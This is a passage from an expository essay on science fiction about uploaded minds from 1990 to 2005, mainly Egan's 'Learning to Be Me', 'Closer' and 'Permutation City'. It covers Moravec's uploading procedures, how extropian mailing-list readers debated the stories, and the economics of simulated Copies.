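# Fiction about uploaded minds, 1990–2005, and the dangers it depicted

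## What uploading means, and who was reading about it in the 1990s

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer. The word "upload" can mean the transfer itself or the resulting mind, which runs as a program. Engineers also call such a mind a brain emulation. Nobody has uploaded a mind. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, six MIT brain researchers still discuss it as hypothetical. It would require a map of more than 100 trillion connections in a single brain.

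Between 1990 and 2005, the science fiction writers Greg Egan, Charles Stross, Vernor Vinge, Ken MacLeod and Charles Platt wrote about people who live as uploads and what might go wrong for them. Some of their most attentive readers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Many of them thought uploading was a real possibility, perhaps within their lifetimes, and argued over the novels alongside technical papers. A few, including Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also wrote analyses of what advanced technology might do to humanity.

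### Two ways to make an upload

Bostrom (1998), in a draft answer for a list of frequently asked questions, described uploading as scanning the synaptic structure of a brain and then running the same computations on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) made the idea more exact by distinguishing emulation from simulation. If x(t) is the full state of a brain at time t and I is its inputs, then its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs, such as speech and movement, are O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its own rule for getting from one state to the next also matches f, so a chatbot that had picked up a dead man's turns of phrase would at best simulate him.

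This standard, taken strictly, is too hard for a brain to meet. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start will eventually make the program behave differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the program's errors stay smaller than the noise already in the brain. The upload then does something the original might well have done.

Scanning means recording a whole brain at once and building the program from the record. This might be possible without destroying the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought the prospects poor. They considered one proposal to thread a network of fibres through the living brain. The fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the volume of blood normally there. The more likely method is to take apart a dead or frozen brain, and anyone who signs up for it has to decide beforehand whether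 the resulting program would be the same person or a replacement. Scanning does not require a theory of how the brain thinks. A complete record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another might be enough. If so, people could copy and sell minds long before anyone knew how to repair one.

Gradual replacement is meant to spare the patient that decision, by swapping the brain for artificial equivalents piece by piece while the patient stays awake. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the best-known version in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, gives the whole operation:

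1. A robot surgeon lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. A cable runs from the hand to a computer.
2. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses that pass between the neurons there. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer.
3. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs nearly match.
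4. The patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the layer's own signals and send out the program's signals instead. The patient should feel no difference.
5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the now useless cells and starts on the next layer.
6. At the end the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the body goes into spasms and dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new body.

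The button matters most because it lets patients check for themselves that nothing has gone missing. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, did not think they could. He argued that a person might easily fail to notice when a small part of the brain stopped working, and that as more of it stopped, less of the person would be left to notice anything, so awareness could gradually fade while the computer carried on as normal.

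Gradual replacement would also be difficult in practice. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, called it a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind", and Sandberg and Bostrom agreed that it was an unlikely first method. The equipment would have to record a living, changing brain and also stand in for it, at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Anyone who could build that could already scan a brain by taking it apart.

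Moravec later offered a gentler variant with the novelist Frederik Pohl. Their article for the popular magazine *Omni*, *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), imagined surgeons sliding a fine comb into the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. A computer records the signals passing through the bundle, builds a model of the person and takes over as the brain fails. Pohl and Moravec admitted that important regions, including the brainstem and cerebellum, have no direct link to the bundle.

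### What changes once a mind is a program

Most of the trouble in the fiction arises because uploading turns x(t), the full state of a mind at one moment, into a computer file. That file can be read out and written back, which nobody can do with the state of a living brain.

Whoever runs the computer can pause an upload by stopping it, keeping the file and starting it again a century later, and the upload will notice no gap. Starting from an older file instead is a reset, which erases everything the upload has lived through since that file was saved. Moravec thought of this as insurance, because if an accident destroyed the machine, a backup tape would yield another you, minus the experiences since the last copy. But an employer could use the same tape to remove a week in which the upload had learned something inconvenient.

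Loading the file into two machines produces branching, in which both programs begin as the same mind but become different people as their experiences differ. The speed of thought is also adjustable. Moravec's patient finds a control that makes it a thousand times faster, so that one calendar month holds more than eighty years of experience. Cheap or overloaded hardware would slow thought down, and a central theme of Egan's *Permutation City* is how slowly an upload with little money has to live.

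Uploads could also edit their own minds. Moravec expected them first to delay boredom, since a mind running a thousand times faster would otherwise find ordinary life unbearably slow. They would then enlarge their memories, and these would be only "the first of many changes".

Finally, files and computers have owners, so an upload, unlike a body, could stop the moment somebody else cancelled an account. Pohl and Moravec jokingly promised their readers eternity for "as long as you go on paying your utility bills". Moravec wrote as if uploads would control all of these operations, and on that assumption most of them look like benefits. The novelists were often more interested in uploads who lacked control or used it badly.

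### Four dangers

Copying a mind is dangerous because it turns one person into several, whose interests can conflict and only one of whom may have legal standing. Suppose you make a copy of yourself on Friday to finish a report and plan to delete it on Monday. By Monday the copy will have its own memories of the weekend, and it may not want to be deleted.

Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about, through self-editing, long experience or pressure from others. An upload who switches off boredom to finish a long job may emerge a subjective century later with no interest in the family he took the job to support. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, doubted that an immortal could avoid such drift. He reasoned that a mind that never grew would come to resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, while a mind that did grow might feel little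 kinship with the person it used to be. Moravec went further, expecting uploads to trade memories and skills until each mostly remembered other people's lives, and he seemed untroubled by this.

Economic displacement happens when uploads, who can work faster than humans and multiply for the price of more computers, take away other people's livelihoods. A firm with one excellent tax accountant on file could run two hundred of her in April and none in May, and no human accountant could match the price. (The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), expected the profits from such workers to pay for creating them.)

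Competition is the wider contest for resources and power between uploads, unmodified humans and de novo AI, which engineers design or train from scratch rather than copy from a brain. Storage is a simple example. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) estimated that a human brain would fit into less than 10^15 bits, but that a human with a simulated body and surroundings might need 10^18. An equally intelligent AI could probably do without the simulated body. If it needed only 10^15 bits, a thousand AIs would fit in the storage used by one upload. This advantage would not necessarily make AI the greater danger. Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human, who would still have the instincts of an animal that evolved to fight.

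### The readers

The readers who left the best record were the extropians, a libertarian-leaning transhumanist movement. The Observer (1995) found them to be mostly American programmers, scientists, philosophy graduates and libertarians. Their organiser was Max More, a philosopher from Bristol. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) dates the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, to 1988 and its email list to 1991. The movement also held conferences, including one in 1995 where the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the keynote speech. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists "self-transformation" as one of the movement's seven principles and includes neurological augmentation under it. The extropians therefore hoped to rewrite their own minds, as characters in the fiction they read did.

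The wider transhumanist movement overlapped heavily with the extropians. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. That July, in *FAQ: General questions*, Bostrom (1998) was using the extropians' list to draft a transhumanist FAQ, to which he had just added a question on uploading. The association published his later version (2003).

The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email on another list, SL4, to 6 February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about future technology. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as an offshoot of the extropians' list that focused on artificial general intelligence. LessWrong, a website about human rationality that grew out of the same circle, didn't open until 2009, so its members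 came to this fiction later, through older members' recommendations.

Much of the extropians' conversation survives. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the announcement of a browsable archive, reports 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Subscribers treated fiction as ordinary working material. In October 1997, More (1997), in *Extropian Principles reading list*, asked them to help him choose the books that would best explain extropian thinking to newcomers. His draft had *Mind Children* in the top ten, and its longest section was fiction, with nineteen titles, including Platt's *The Silicon Man*, two books by Egan and Vinge's *True Names*.

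Egan's *Permutation City* was missing. Over the next two days, people replied about many books and disagreed sharply about this one. More (1997) counted Egan among his favourite writers but was "not so keen" on this book. Yudkowsky (1997) quoted a passage from it and declared it required reading, a rating he did not give even to *True Names*. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the emulation study with Bostrom, considered it *the* book about uploading, though not a good novel (Sandberg, 1997). Finney (1997), a programmer, thought its metaphysics implausible and explained why at some length.

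Subscribers also brought up the novels when nobody had asked for a book. In October 1996, one argued that an upload would start a second stream of consciousness and leave the first in the brain. Broderick (1996), a science fiction writer, pointed him to Egan's stories and then said that a copy of a living person is obviously another person. Subscribers criticized the fiction too. In one story, the uploaders left out some memories to save space. A reader objected that this could not work if the brain spreads each memory across its whole network. Hara Ra (1997) replied that extropians seemed to be ahead of most science fiction writers, but that it was fun to read them and complain.

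A thread about books attracts people who like books, and a handful of names cannot represent 2,000 authors. Still, these names include the movement's founder and several of its best-known thinkers, and the magazine *Extropy* also covered such books. According to the contents list on the wiki Reboil, it reviewed *Mind Children*, *The Silicon Man* and *Permutation City*, and issue 13 carried Hanson's essay on uploads and a piece by Platt, "Two Questions for Extropians".

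### The fiction

Fiction about minds in machines predates 1990. In Vinge's *True Names* (1981), an old woman moves her personality into the computer network a little at a time. In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), robots offer their ageing designer immortality and take his brain apart to record it. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a dead hacker survives as a recording and asks to be erased.

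The main works from 1990 to 2005 are these:

- 1990: Greg Egan, "Learning to Be Me", a short story about a device in the skull that learns to imitate the brain
- 1991: Charles Platt, *The Silicon Man*, a novel about a secret uploading project
- 1992: Greg Egan, "Closer", a short story about a couple who want to know each other's minds completely
- 1994: Greg Egan, *Permutation City*, a novel about uploads who depend on rented computing power
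- 1996: Ken MacLeod, *The Stone Canal*, a novel in which uploads begin as labour
- 1997: Greg Egan, *Diaspora*, a novel about a long-lived society of software minds
- 1998: Ken MacLeod, *The Cassini Division*, a novel about humans who regard uploads as the enemy
- 2001–2005: Charles Stross, *Accelerando*, a series of magazine stories and then a book, about a family living through the Singularity, the point after which minds smarter than humans make the future unforeseeable
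- 2003: Vernor Vinge, "The Cookie Monster", a novella about new employees at a technology company

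## Egan's "Learning to Be Me" and "Closer": how would anyone know the copy is faithful?

Egan published "Learning to Be Me" in the magazine *Interzone* in July 1990, and SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* ranks it among the finest science fiction stories of its period. Its characters become uploads by neither scanning nor gradual replacement. Instead, a computer inside the skull spends years learning to imitate the brain and then takes over:

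1. Surgeons implant a small computer, the Ndoli Device, in a child's head. Everybody calls it the jewel.
2. The jewel receives the same signals from the senses as the brain and produces its own responses. These go nowhere, because only the brain controls the body.
3. A part called the teacher compares the jewel's output with the brain's. Whenever they differ, the teacher adjusts the jewel to bring it into line.
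4. In early adulthood the owner has an operation known as the switch. Surgeons connect the jewel to the body, then remove the brain and destroy it.
5. From then on the jewel runs without a teacher. It can last for a billion years.

The attraction of switching to the jewel is immortality. In *Learning to Be Me by Greg Egan*, Russell (2022) traces how the unnamed narrator's doubts about the switch develop as he grows up. At six he learns about the jewel from his parents and works out that it must be wondering about him exactly as he wonders about it. When he is fourteen his parents tell him that they have switched, and they seem the same as ever. At sixteen he tells his girlfriend that he would rather die at ninety than kill himself at thirty, the usual age for the switch, and leave a machine in his place. She asks how he knows that she hasn't switched already, and he can only appeal to telepathy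 and magic.

Later he and his wife, Daphne, agree to switch together, but he runs away at the last minute and stays away for a year. Daphne files for divorce and writes to tell him how easy it was. He books the operation again. Two months before it, the teacher breaks down and he can no longer control his body. He panics, then understands that he is the jewel and that the body is obeying the brain, as it always has.

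Nobody else can find this out. The narrator is the jewel, and he can't call for help because the jewel doesn't yet control the body. The healthy brain still does, so the man everyone meets behaves normally. When the surgeons destroy that brain and give the jewel the body, other people see only a routine operation.

Personal Anthology's *‘Learning to Be Me’ by Greg Egan* (2025) describes the problem as how to tell whether you are the backup. You couldn't tell while the teacher was working, because if the jewel ever thought "I must be the jewel" and the brain didn't, the teacher would remove that difference.

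### What years of correction can prove

Egan argues that a copy's matching behaviour under correction does not show that its inner mind matches, or that the match will last once correction stops. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the teacher checks the outputs O(t) but not the rule f, and a machine with the wrong rule can give the right outputs for a long time.

Suppose a brain responds to any number n with 2n, but the jewel, trained so far only on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, has learned the rule 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3).

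| Input | Brain | Jewel | Did training cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 34 | No |

The teacher finds no errors, so it has nothing to correct. Training on the number 4 would expose this particular jewel, but multiplying the extra term by (n − 4) gives another wrong rule that passes all four tests. Some wrong rule will fit any list of training cases, however long. New cases start to arrive at the switch. A jewel trained on thirty years of one life has no examples of how its owner would behave at two hundred.

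Correction can also hide a fault in the jewel. Suppose the jewel makes an error of 0.01 at every step, and any uncorrected error grows by 10% per step. If the teacher removes the error each time, the jewel is never off by more than 0.01. Once the teacher is turned off, the first uncorrected error alone grows to about 117 times its original size after another fifty steps, which is more than 1.

The narrator's jewel may still have been a good copy. Brains are probably chaotic enough that even two excellent copies would drift apart, and this jewel had another reason to drift because it was suddenly trapped in a body it couldn't control. The fairer test is whether it still acts as the original might have. One could turn the teacher off for a day and compare the jewel's outputs with the brain's, but that would create a second person, helpless and probably terrified, whom the teacher would then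 have to erase by correcting the jewel to match the brain again.

Four years before Egan, Moravec (1986) described a similar device in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. It is a computer, perhaps worn like eyeglasses, that studies its owner for years until it can fool the owner's friends on the phone. When the owner dies, it moves into a mechanical body and carries on. Moravec offered this as a gentler choice for people who found surgery or scanning too invasive. But the owner's friends are the ones who check the mimic, whereas gradual replacement at least lets patients check the program from the inside by pressing a button.

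In the same essay, Moravec argued that a person is a pattern, so destroying one of two copies at the moment of copying kills nobody, but destroying either one after they have lived separately for a year is murder. By that standard an ordinary switch is harmless, because the jewel and the brain have had the same thoughts until the operation. The narrator's switch comes after two months of separate lives. Moravec thought a short separation would mean only a small loss, but in those two months the jewel discovers that it is the jewel, and the brain dies without ever finding out.

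### The extropians disagree about the jewel

Sullivan (1997), in *neurochip; LIT*, told the extropians' list on 27 November that he had just finished *Axiomatic*, the 1995 collection that includes "Learning to Be Me". He was delighted to find a method of uploading that worked by imitation, but he saw practical drawbacks. The jewel would have to be much smaller than a brain and use much less power, or it would boil the brain beside it, and it would be useless to people already frozen.

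He also wondered what the teacher should measure. Much of what a brain does never shows in speech or movement, and anyone who could measure this hidden activity might be able to scan the brain directly. Still, he thought that if a jewel matched someone's words and actions for ten years, one might presume it matched on the inside too.

A subscriber called Mark questioned this assumption in a message that Anders Sandberg quoted the next day. He said a computer that duplicated his brain and also acted like him would more or less convince him. But he saw no good reason why a network trained on his outputs should resemble him internally, so he thought it unlikely to keep acting like him once disconnected. Sandberg told him to read the story, whose narrator has the same worry.

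Sullivan replied that the brain and the jewel are both networks that can rewire themselves. They have had the same inputs, and after twenty years they give the same outputs. They probably started with different structures, but the jewel can change its own, and he couldn't see what it would resemble other than the brain.

This argument is better than its tone suggests. In the arithmetic example, any number of wrong rules fit the training cases, but a real network would not be equally likely to learn all of them. If the jewel works enough like a brain and has lived through everything the brain has, a brain-like rule may be by far the most likely result. But that is an assumption about how such networks learn, and neither man offered evidence on it. Resemblance also comes in degrees. Even a jewel as similar to its owner as an identical twin, though remarkable engineering, would be a poor way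 for the owner to survive.

Nor is scanning as safe as Mark assumed. In January 1998 Egan told the online magazine *noise!* that a map of the brain's connections and their strengths might not be enough. A scan might also need much more about every cell, such as which genes were switched on. If the engineers left out something that mattered, the upload would be unfaithful from the start, and there would be no brain still running beside it for comparison. (One extropian, whom Emlyn quoted in December 2000, preferred gradual replacement for a related reason: it would catch small bugs before they became large ones.)

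The thread also gives a little evidence of how far the idea had spread. Broderick had supposed that the jewel was a standard idea in uploading by then, and he was surprised that Sullivan had only just come across it. Sullivan answered that if people had been listing it on extropian websites and mailing lists, he had missed it completely.

### Dennett's version, and a reader who would refuse the switch

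In 1978, before Egan, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote about a spare mind trapped in someone else's routine. Straight (1998), in *Did Egan plagarize Daniel Dennett?*, asked a science fiction newsgroup about the likeness between Egan's story and Dennett's piece.

In *Where Am I?*, Dennett makes himself the main character. Surgeons in Houston put his brain in a vat and connect it to his body by radio, so that he can retrieve a warhead whose radiation would damage the brain. They also build a computer duplicate of the brain, called Hubert, and feed it the same inputs. For weeks the outputs are identical, which Dennett calls encouraging but not proof that Hubert has the brain's functional structure. He is given a switch that puts either the brain or Hubert in charge of his body, and he feels no difference between them. When he flips it again at the end of a lecture, the mind that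 takes over frantically thanks God. The brain and Hubert had begun to differ slightly two weeks earlier, and the difference had grown, leaving one of them aware but unable to control the body.

Hubert had no teacher to correct it. The scientists only compared its outputs with the brain's, so those weeks of agreement were a proper test, and a harder one than any jewel has to pass, yet the two still stopped matching later.

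Egan joined the newsgroup discussion on 16 May. He said he must have read Dennett's story in the early 1980s, in the anthology *The Mind's I*, but did not recall it and had not modelled his own on it. If he had remembered it, he probably wouldn't have written "Learning to Be Me". He pointed out that he had credited another book of Dennett's, *Consciousness Explained*, as an influence on the story "Mister Volition" and on part of *Diaspora*. His account is believable because, as another reader, Andrea Leistra, observed, the consequences follow rather naturally once a writer has thought of a duplicate that nobody can tell from the original.

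In *Dennett vs. Egan, different horror levels, same ideas*, dog-envier finds mostly comedy in Dennett's story and horror in Egan's. The plots partly explain the difference. Dennett's two minds can both survive, and the one who gets out promises to find a second body and toss a coin for the old one. In Egan's story, the operation is final and there is nobody to bargain with.

Ken MacLeod, who wrote *The Stone Canal*, preferred Egan's version and told the same newsgroup that thinking about it still made his chest tighten. He would refuse to switch. His objection went further than Mark's, because he did not believe a computer could be conscious, however well it behaved. A simulated mind, he wrote, is "no more conscious than a weather simulation is wet". He thought consciousness depended on what neurons physically do, and that modelling their activity was not enough. When someone asked what he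 would do if he couldn't tell who had switched, MacLeod conceded that he wouldn't know unless they told him, and suggested that in Egan's world the safe rule might be never to trust anyone over thirty.

If MacLeod is right, comparing outputs could never settle the matter. Mike Arnautov objected that behaviour is all we have to go on, even with other humans. Mike Scott answered that other people also have brains built like ours, so concluding that they are conscious takes a smaller leap. The switch removes that second reason, and if the jewel isn't conscious, people who switch are queuing up to be killed. But if jewels are conscious, refusing to believe it means treating living people as objects. Bob Hearn was sure that such a device would exist one day, and he feared that if it came in his lifetime, he would face a society that didn't believe he existed and denied him rights.

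### "Closer": two minds that match too well

In "Closer" (Egan, 1992), nearly everyone switches at eighteen, and the jewel now imitates the brain down to individual neurons, which would answer some of Mark's doubts. Many of the narrator Michael's friends were nervous about switching, but he had no qualms because he had thought of himself as the jewel from an early age. He worries instead about whether he can ever know what it is like to be his partner, Sian. They swap bodies, then live as two women and as two men, but he learns very little about her.

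A researcher named Craig Bentley offers couples eight hours with identical minds. Over ten minutes, he gives Michael and Sian equal access to each other's memories. Over another ten, he shifts both personalities to a compromise between the two, until their jewels have all the same connections with the same strengths. He then makes them unconscious to put the jewels into the same state, and wakes them in identical robot bodies in separate, matching rooms. At the end he reverses the process but lets them keep their memories of it.

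Even the merged mind in "Closer," which remembers being both Michael and Sian, can't tell whether they experienced the world alike. It feels no fundamental change, but that may be because remembering recasts every memory into familiar terms. If so, then someone who could remember life both as a brain and as a jewel might still be unable to say whether the copy had been faithful.

The couple in "Closer" do learn each other's every small lie and hidden resentment. These no longer hurt, and there is nothing to forgive, because each understands the other completely. But they stay together for only another week. Sian has always wanted a lover who was partly a stranger, and now she knows everything about Michael. They part because they are no longer different enough from each other, whereas "Learning to Be Me" is about a difference that nobody can detect.

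The reversal was also imperfect. Michael notices that he now shares Sian's taste for mystery, although he had wanted the opposite before the experiment. The two had worried about this while their memories were merging. A jewel has no sharp line between memory and personality, so Bentley could restore their memories and accidentally leave some personality changes in place. This value drift was unintended, unlike the deliberate self-editing in *Permutation City*. The couple could have gone back to the snapshots that the law had required Bentley to take of both jewels beforehand, but they would then have had to ask him why they had done so.

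## Permutation City: what it costs to keep a mind running

The uploads in Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), called Copies, run on other people's computers, and somebody has to pay for every second they live. The jewel in his short stories, by contrast, sits in its owner's skull and can run for a billion years at no cost. Hlavaty (2019), in *Permutation City by Greg Egan*, dates the novel's action to 2045–2052, by which time clinics can scan a brain reliably but computing power is scarce. Traders buy and sell computing power on a world market called the QIPS Exchange, named after the unit they trade, quadrillions of instructions per second.

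### The missing exit

The novel opens in June 2045. Paul Durham wakes in a sunny bedroom and remembers going to a clinic in Sydney for a scan. He says a password, a control panel appears in mid-air, and he knows that he is the Copy. He wants to stop at once. People call this baling out, and the program for it gives him a parachute with a release lever. He pulls the lever and it comes off in his hand. Inside the pack is a letter from the original Durham, who explains that he couldn't afford another scan and found someone to alter the program. (Egan later casts doubt on whether this man was ever a Copy, but here he has no reason to question it.)

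Wanting to leave is fairly common. In the same chapter, Egan reports that 98% of Copies come from people who were very old or terminally ill, and that 15% of these Copies bale out, usually within hours. All Copies of the young and healthy have baled out so far. If the remaining 2% of Copies all belong to that group, the overall rate is 0.98 × 15% + 0.02 × 100%, or about one in six. Hlavaty is therefore wrong that most new Copies have themselves turned off.

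Durham's four earlier Copies all quit within fifteen subjective minutes. He reran them hundreds of times, changing their surroundings in the hope of distracting them, but they still wanted to quit. A dying person who becomes a Copy has no healthy life to go back to, whereas Durham's Copy knows that another man is living in his apartment, spending his money and sleeping with his girlfriend. Even so, the experience can be horrible for anyone. According to Vanderbeke (2024), in *The Digital Hereafter*, the first Copy made said on waking that it was "like being buried alive".

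The original Durham would never have gone ahead without the Copy's exit, because he might have woken up as the Copy. Once the scan was over, he knew that he hadn't, and the exit became an obstacle to his research. The Copy is ashamed as well as angry because he recognises the reasoning as his own. People normally have a good motive to protect their future selves, but that motive can disappear when they are copied.

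The law does nothing to replace the bale-out option. Software makers have to include it only because certain international technical standards require it, so removing it breaks a rule about programs and doesn't count as an attack on a person. Durham has also cut the Copy's link to the outside world. If the Copy killed himself with a kitchen knife, Durham could restart him from the scan without the knife. The Copy can withhold only his cooperation, and he demands to be an equal partner in the experiments. Durham agrees immediately, which is easy because the Copy can't hold him to the promise.

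### The price of a day

A Copy's brain runs seventeen times slower than a living one. When the original Durham speaks, the Copy hears a short squeak and then a replay four octaves lower (about the right correction, since that divides the pitch by sixteen). Living visitors have to slow their minds to match, so a five-hour visit to a great-grandfather would take about three and a half days of real time, and most relatives prefer to exchange videos.

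The programmers have already saved all the computing they can. They simulate in detail only what the Copy is looking at. The people in the street are recordings that feel as hard as steel, and a set of rough rules produces the taste of the muesli. Most of the computing goes into the Copy's body, above all his brain. Out of spite, he takes a twenty-minute shower because simulating the moving water will add to the bill of the man he was copied from.

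Farnell notes in *Attempting Immortality* (2000) that even the wealthiest Copies run seventeen times slower than real time. The blog Strata of the World, in its review *Book* (2018), puts the slowdown for the poor at a factor of tens or hundreds.

An example with invented prices shows how the market produces this gap. Suppose the computing for one subjective day costs C, and a Copy can spend Y on it per outside day. Its slowdown is then 17 or C/Y, whichever is larger. This assumes that running at half the speed costs half as much per outside day. Robin Hanson assumes roughly the same in his outline of *The Age of Em*, a later book about an economy of uploads. Let C be $1,700, so full speed costs $100 per outside day, and then suppose the price doubles.

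| | Rich Copy | Poor Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Income per outside day | $400 | $10 |
| Outside time for one subjective day, before | 17 days | 170 days |
| Outside time for one subjective day, after | 17 days | 340 days |
| Subjective time in ten outside years, before | 7 months | 21 days |
| Subjective time in ten outside years, after | 7 months | 11 days |

The rich Copy's bill rises from $100 to $200 per outside day, and he still has money left over. The poor Copy was already spending everything on computing, so he can only run more slowly. The very richest don't need the market because their trusts own private computers. A price rise might even benefit them by making those machines more valuable.

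Slowing down does let a small fund last. The poor Copy's $10 a day could come from about $91,000 invested at 4% a year. If he ran at full speed at the original price, he would exhaust the fund in a little over two and a half years, after about 57 subjective days. At a slowdown of 170, he can live on the interest indefinitely. When prices rise too high for a Copy to run at any useful speed, the operators store it as a snapshot until computing gets cheaper.

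This need not feel like poverty to a Copy, because a subjective day is just as long at any slowdown. But poor Copies lose the outside world, where their children can grow old in what feels to the Copies like a few months. Farnell highlights the novel's phrase "economics of ontology" for this arrangement, in which the price of computing determines whether a Copy exists on a given afternoon.

### Rich, but not legally people

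Copies cannot vote or take legal action, as Vanderbeke points out, because they are legally software. Many were wealthy in life, and Hlavaty notes that they keep control of their originals' property, but they hold it through trusts and depend on living people to act for them. A Copy could not sue a trustee who robbed it. Copies who rent hardware also depend on its owner. The Copy in the opening chapter knows that he is running on a block of optical crystal in a basement vault, but not which city the vault is in, because the contract went to the lowest bidder.

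A government could seize the trusts of rich Copies or switch off their machines, even if their wealth protects them from the market. Durham, who by 2050 is selling rich Copies a refuge that nobody can shut down, tells one of them how this might happen. He predicts that demand for computing from Copies and weather control will grow faster than supply, and that governments will eventually ban Copies worldwide, confiscate their trusts and destroy their scan files. He has a reason to frighten his customers, since he wants two million ecus from each of them.

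The shortage of computing power has already begun. Operation Butterfly aims to prevent the typhoons that climate change has made worse in south-east Asia. Weather is chaotic, so a tiny change in one place can have large effects elsewhere, and a detailed enough simulation of the air and oceans might show which small changes in water temperature would stop a typhoon from forming. The project buys up nearly all the computing power on the market. Vanderbeke notes that it sometimes takes everything, and Copies stop running until it has finished. Voters could side with the project without hating Copies, if they put the lives of people in the path of a typhoon ahead of the afterlives of millionaires.

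The Copy listening to Durham is more hopeful. He expects scanning to become cheap enough for almost everyone, and then people will want rights for the Copies they intend to become. Durham replies that long before then, the privileged class of Copies will have grown larger and more threatening to the majority who still can't join it. Vanderbeke doubts that cheap scanning would help, because the dead would soon outnumber the living and could outvote them. A rich Copy could also make hundreds of duplicates before an election and delete them afterwards. A law might allow only one vote per scan, but then most of the people made from those scans would have no vote.

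Slowdown makes all these political risks worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each outside year that somebody shuts down every Copy for good. A Copy at a slowdown of 17 takes 17 outside years to live one subjective year, so its chance of being shut down in that time is about 16%. At a slowdown of 170, the chance is about 82%. A poor Copy may therefore have very little subjective time left, even if its fund will last forever.

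### Maria's mother and the Slow Clubs

Maria Deluca, a programmer in Egan's novel, is one of the living people who can't afford to have a mind scanned and kept running. Her contracts have dried up, and she spends her dwindling savings on computer time for her hobby, a simulated world called the Autoverse. Her mother has cancer. When Durham offers Maria a strange but well-paid job designing the beginnings of life for an Autoverse planet, she takes it to pay for her mother's scan. Farnell reads this as a bargain with the devil, in which Maria trades her soul for her mother's life.

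Most people who become Copies have already spent millions on ordinary medicine, so a family like Maria's normally can't afford a scan. After the scan, there is also the expense of computing. At the prices in the example, an upload needs about $912,500 invested at 4% to run at full speed on the interest, and twice that once the price of computing doubles. Maria's fee might pay for her mother's scan and still leave her mother running slowly.

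Maria's mother thinks copying is unnatural and doesn't want it done to her, but Maria keeps trying to raise the money. The market shuts out people who can't pay, and a loving relative may try to pay for copying someone who refuses on principle.

Slow Copies can socialize at the Slow Clubs, where everyone agrees to run at the speed of the slowest person present. Without this rule, a Copy at a slowdown of 17 would wait twenty subjective minutes for a friend at 340 to finish a one-minute story. With it, an hour's conversation takes both of them 340 hours of outside time, or about two weeks. The faster Copy pays no more for that hour, because a subjective hour takes the same amount of computing at any speed. He does lose outside time, but that matters little if nobody outside is waiting for him.

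Some Copies, called Witnesses, spend their time watching world events rush past. A Copy running 340 times slower than real time sees a decade of news in eleven days. Others, including a Copy named Peer, join a movement called Solipsist Nation and reject the outside world, so they no longer care how slowly they run.

### Too slow to hire

In *Permutation City*, living people keep their jobs and Copies can't get any, the reverse of the usual economic displacement, in which uploads take jobs from the living. If everyone works one shift a day, a living employee works seventeen shifts in the time the fastest Copy works one. A Copy running 170 times slower than a living person works about two shifts a year. Strata of the World explains that this makes poor Copies useless for most jobs, so they can't earn the money to run faster. Rich Copies live on their investments.

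Slowness alone doesn't fully explain this. A firm could run seventeen Copies of a good accountant at once and, on work that divides easily, get as much done as she did when she was alive. But at $1,700 for a subjective day, each Copy's eight-hour shift costs about $567 in computing before the firm pays her anything, and a living accountant who earned $300 a day would be cheaper. The result therefore depends on the assumption that an hour of simulated thought costs more than an hour of a living person's work.

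The Copy in the opening chapter expects computers to become fast enough eventually, and considers having himself suspended until they do. But in 2050, five years later, Egan's Copies still run at least seventeen times slower than real time. Processors have stopped getting steadily cheaper, while demand for them keeps growing. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold instead, the accountant's shift would cost less than $6, and living accountants would be the ones looking for other work, as they are in Hanson's essays about cheap, fast uploads.

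## Permutation City: copying yourself, editing yourself and leaving the world behind

The Copies in *Permutation City* face other dangers besides running out of money. Paul Durham, Peer and Thomas Riemann, three of its main characters, are harmed mostly by what they do to themselves and to their own duplicates. More computing power would not have saved them. Halfway through the novel, duplicates of all three move to Elysium, a sealed world where computing power never runs short, but their troubles continue there.

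### Durham's experiments

Durham tests whether a Copy can tell how a computer is running it. He has the computer calculate the Copy's states at longer and longer intervals, then in the wrong order, and finally on thousands of groups of processors around the world, at scattered times, but the Copy feels no difference.

The Copy consented to this before the scan, when he was still Durham. But a man about to be scanned can expect two futures and choose to think about the better one. In the prologue, the Copy realises that he had kept up his courage by thinking about the Durham who would stay outside, and so had never really faced what would happen to the Copy. Four earlier Copies had told him what it was like, but he had refused to believe that they knew his mind better than he did.

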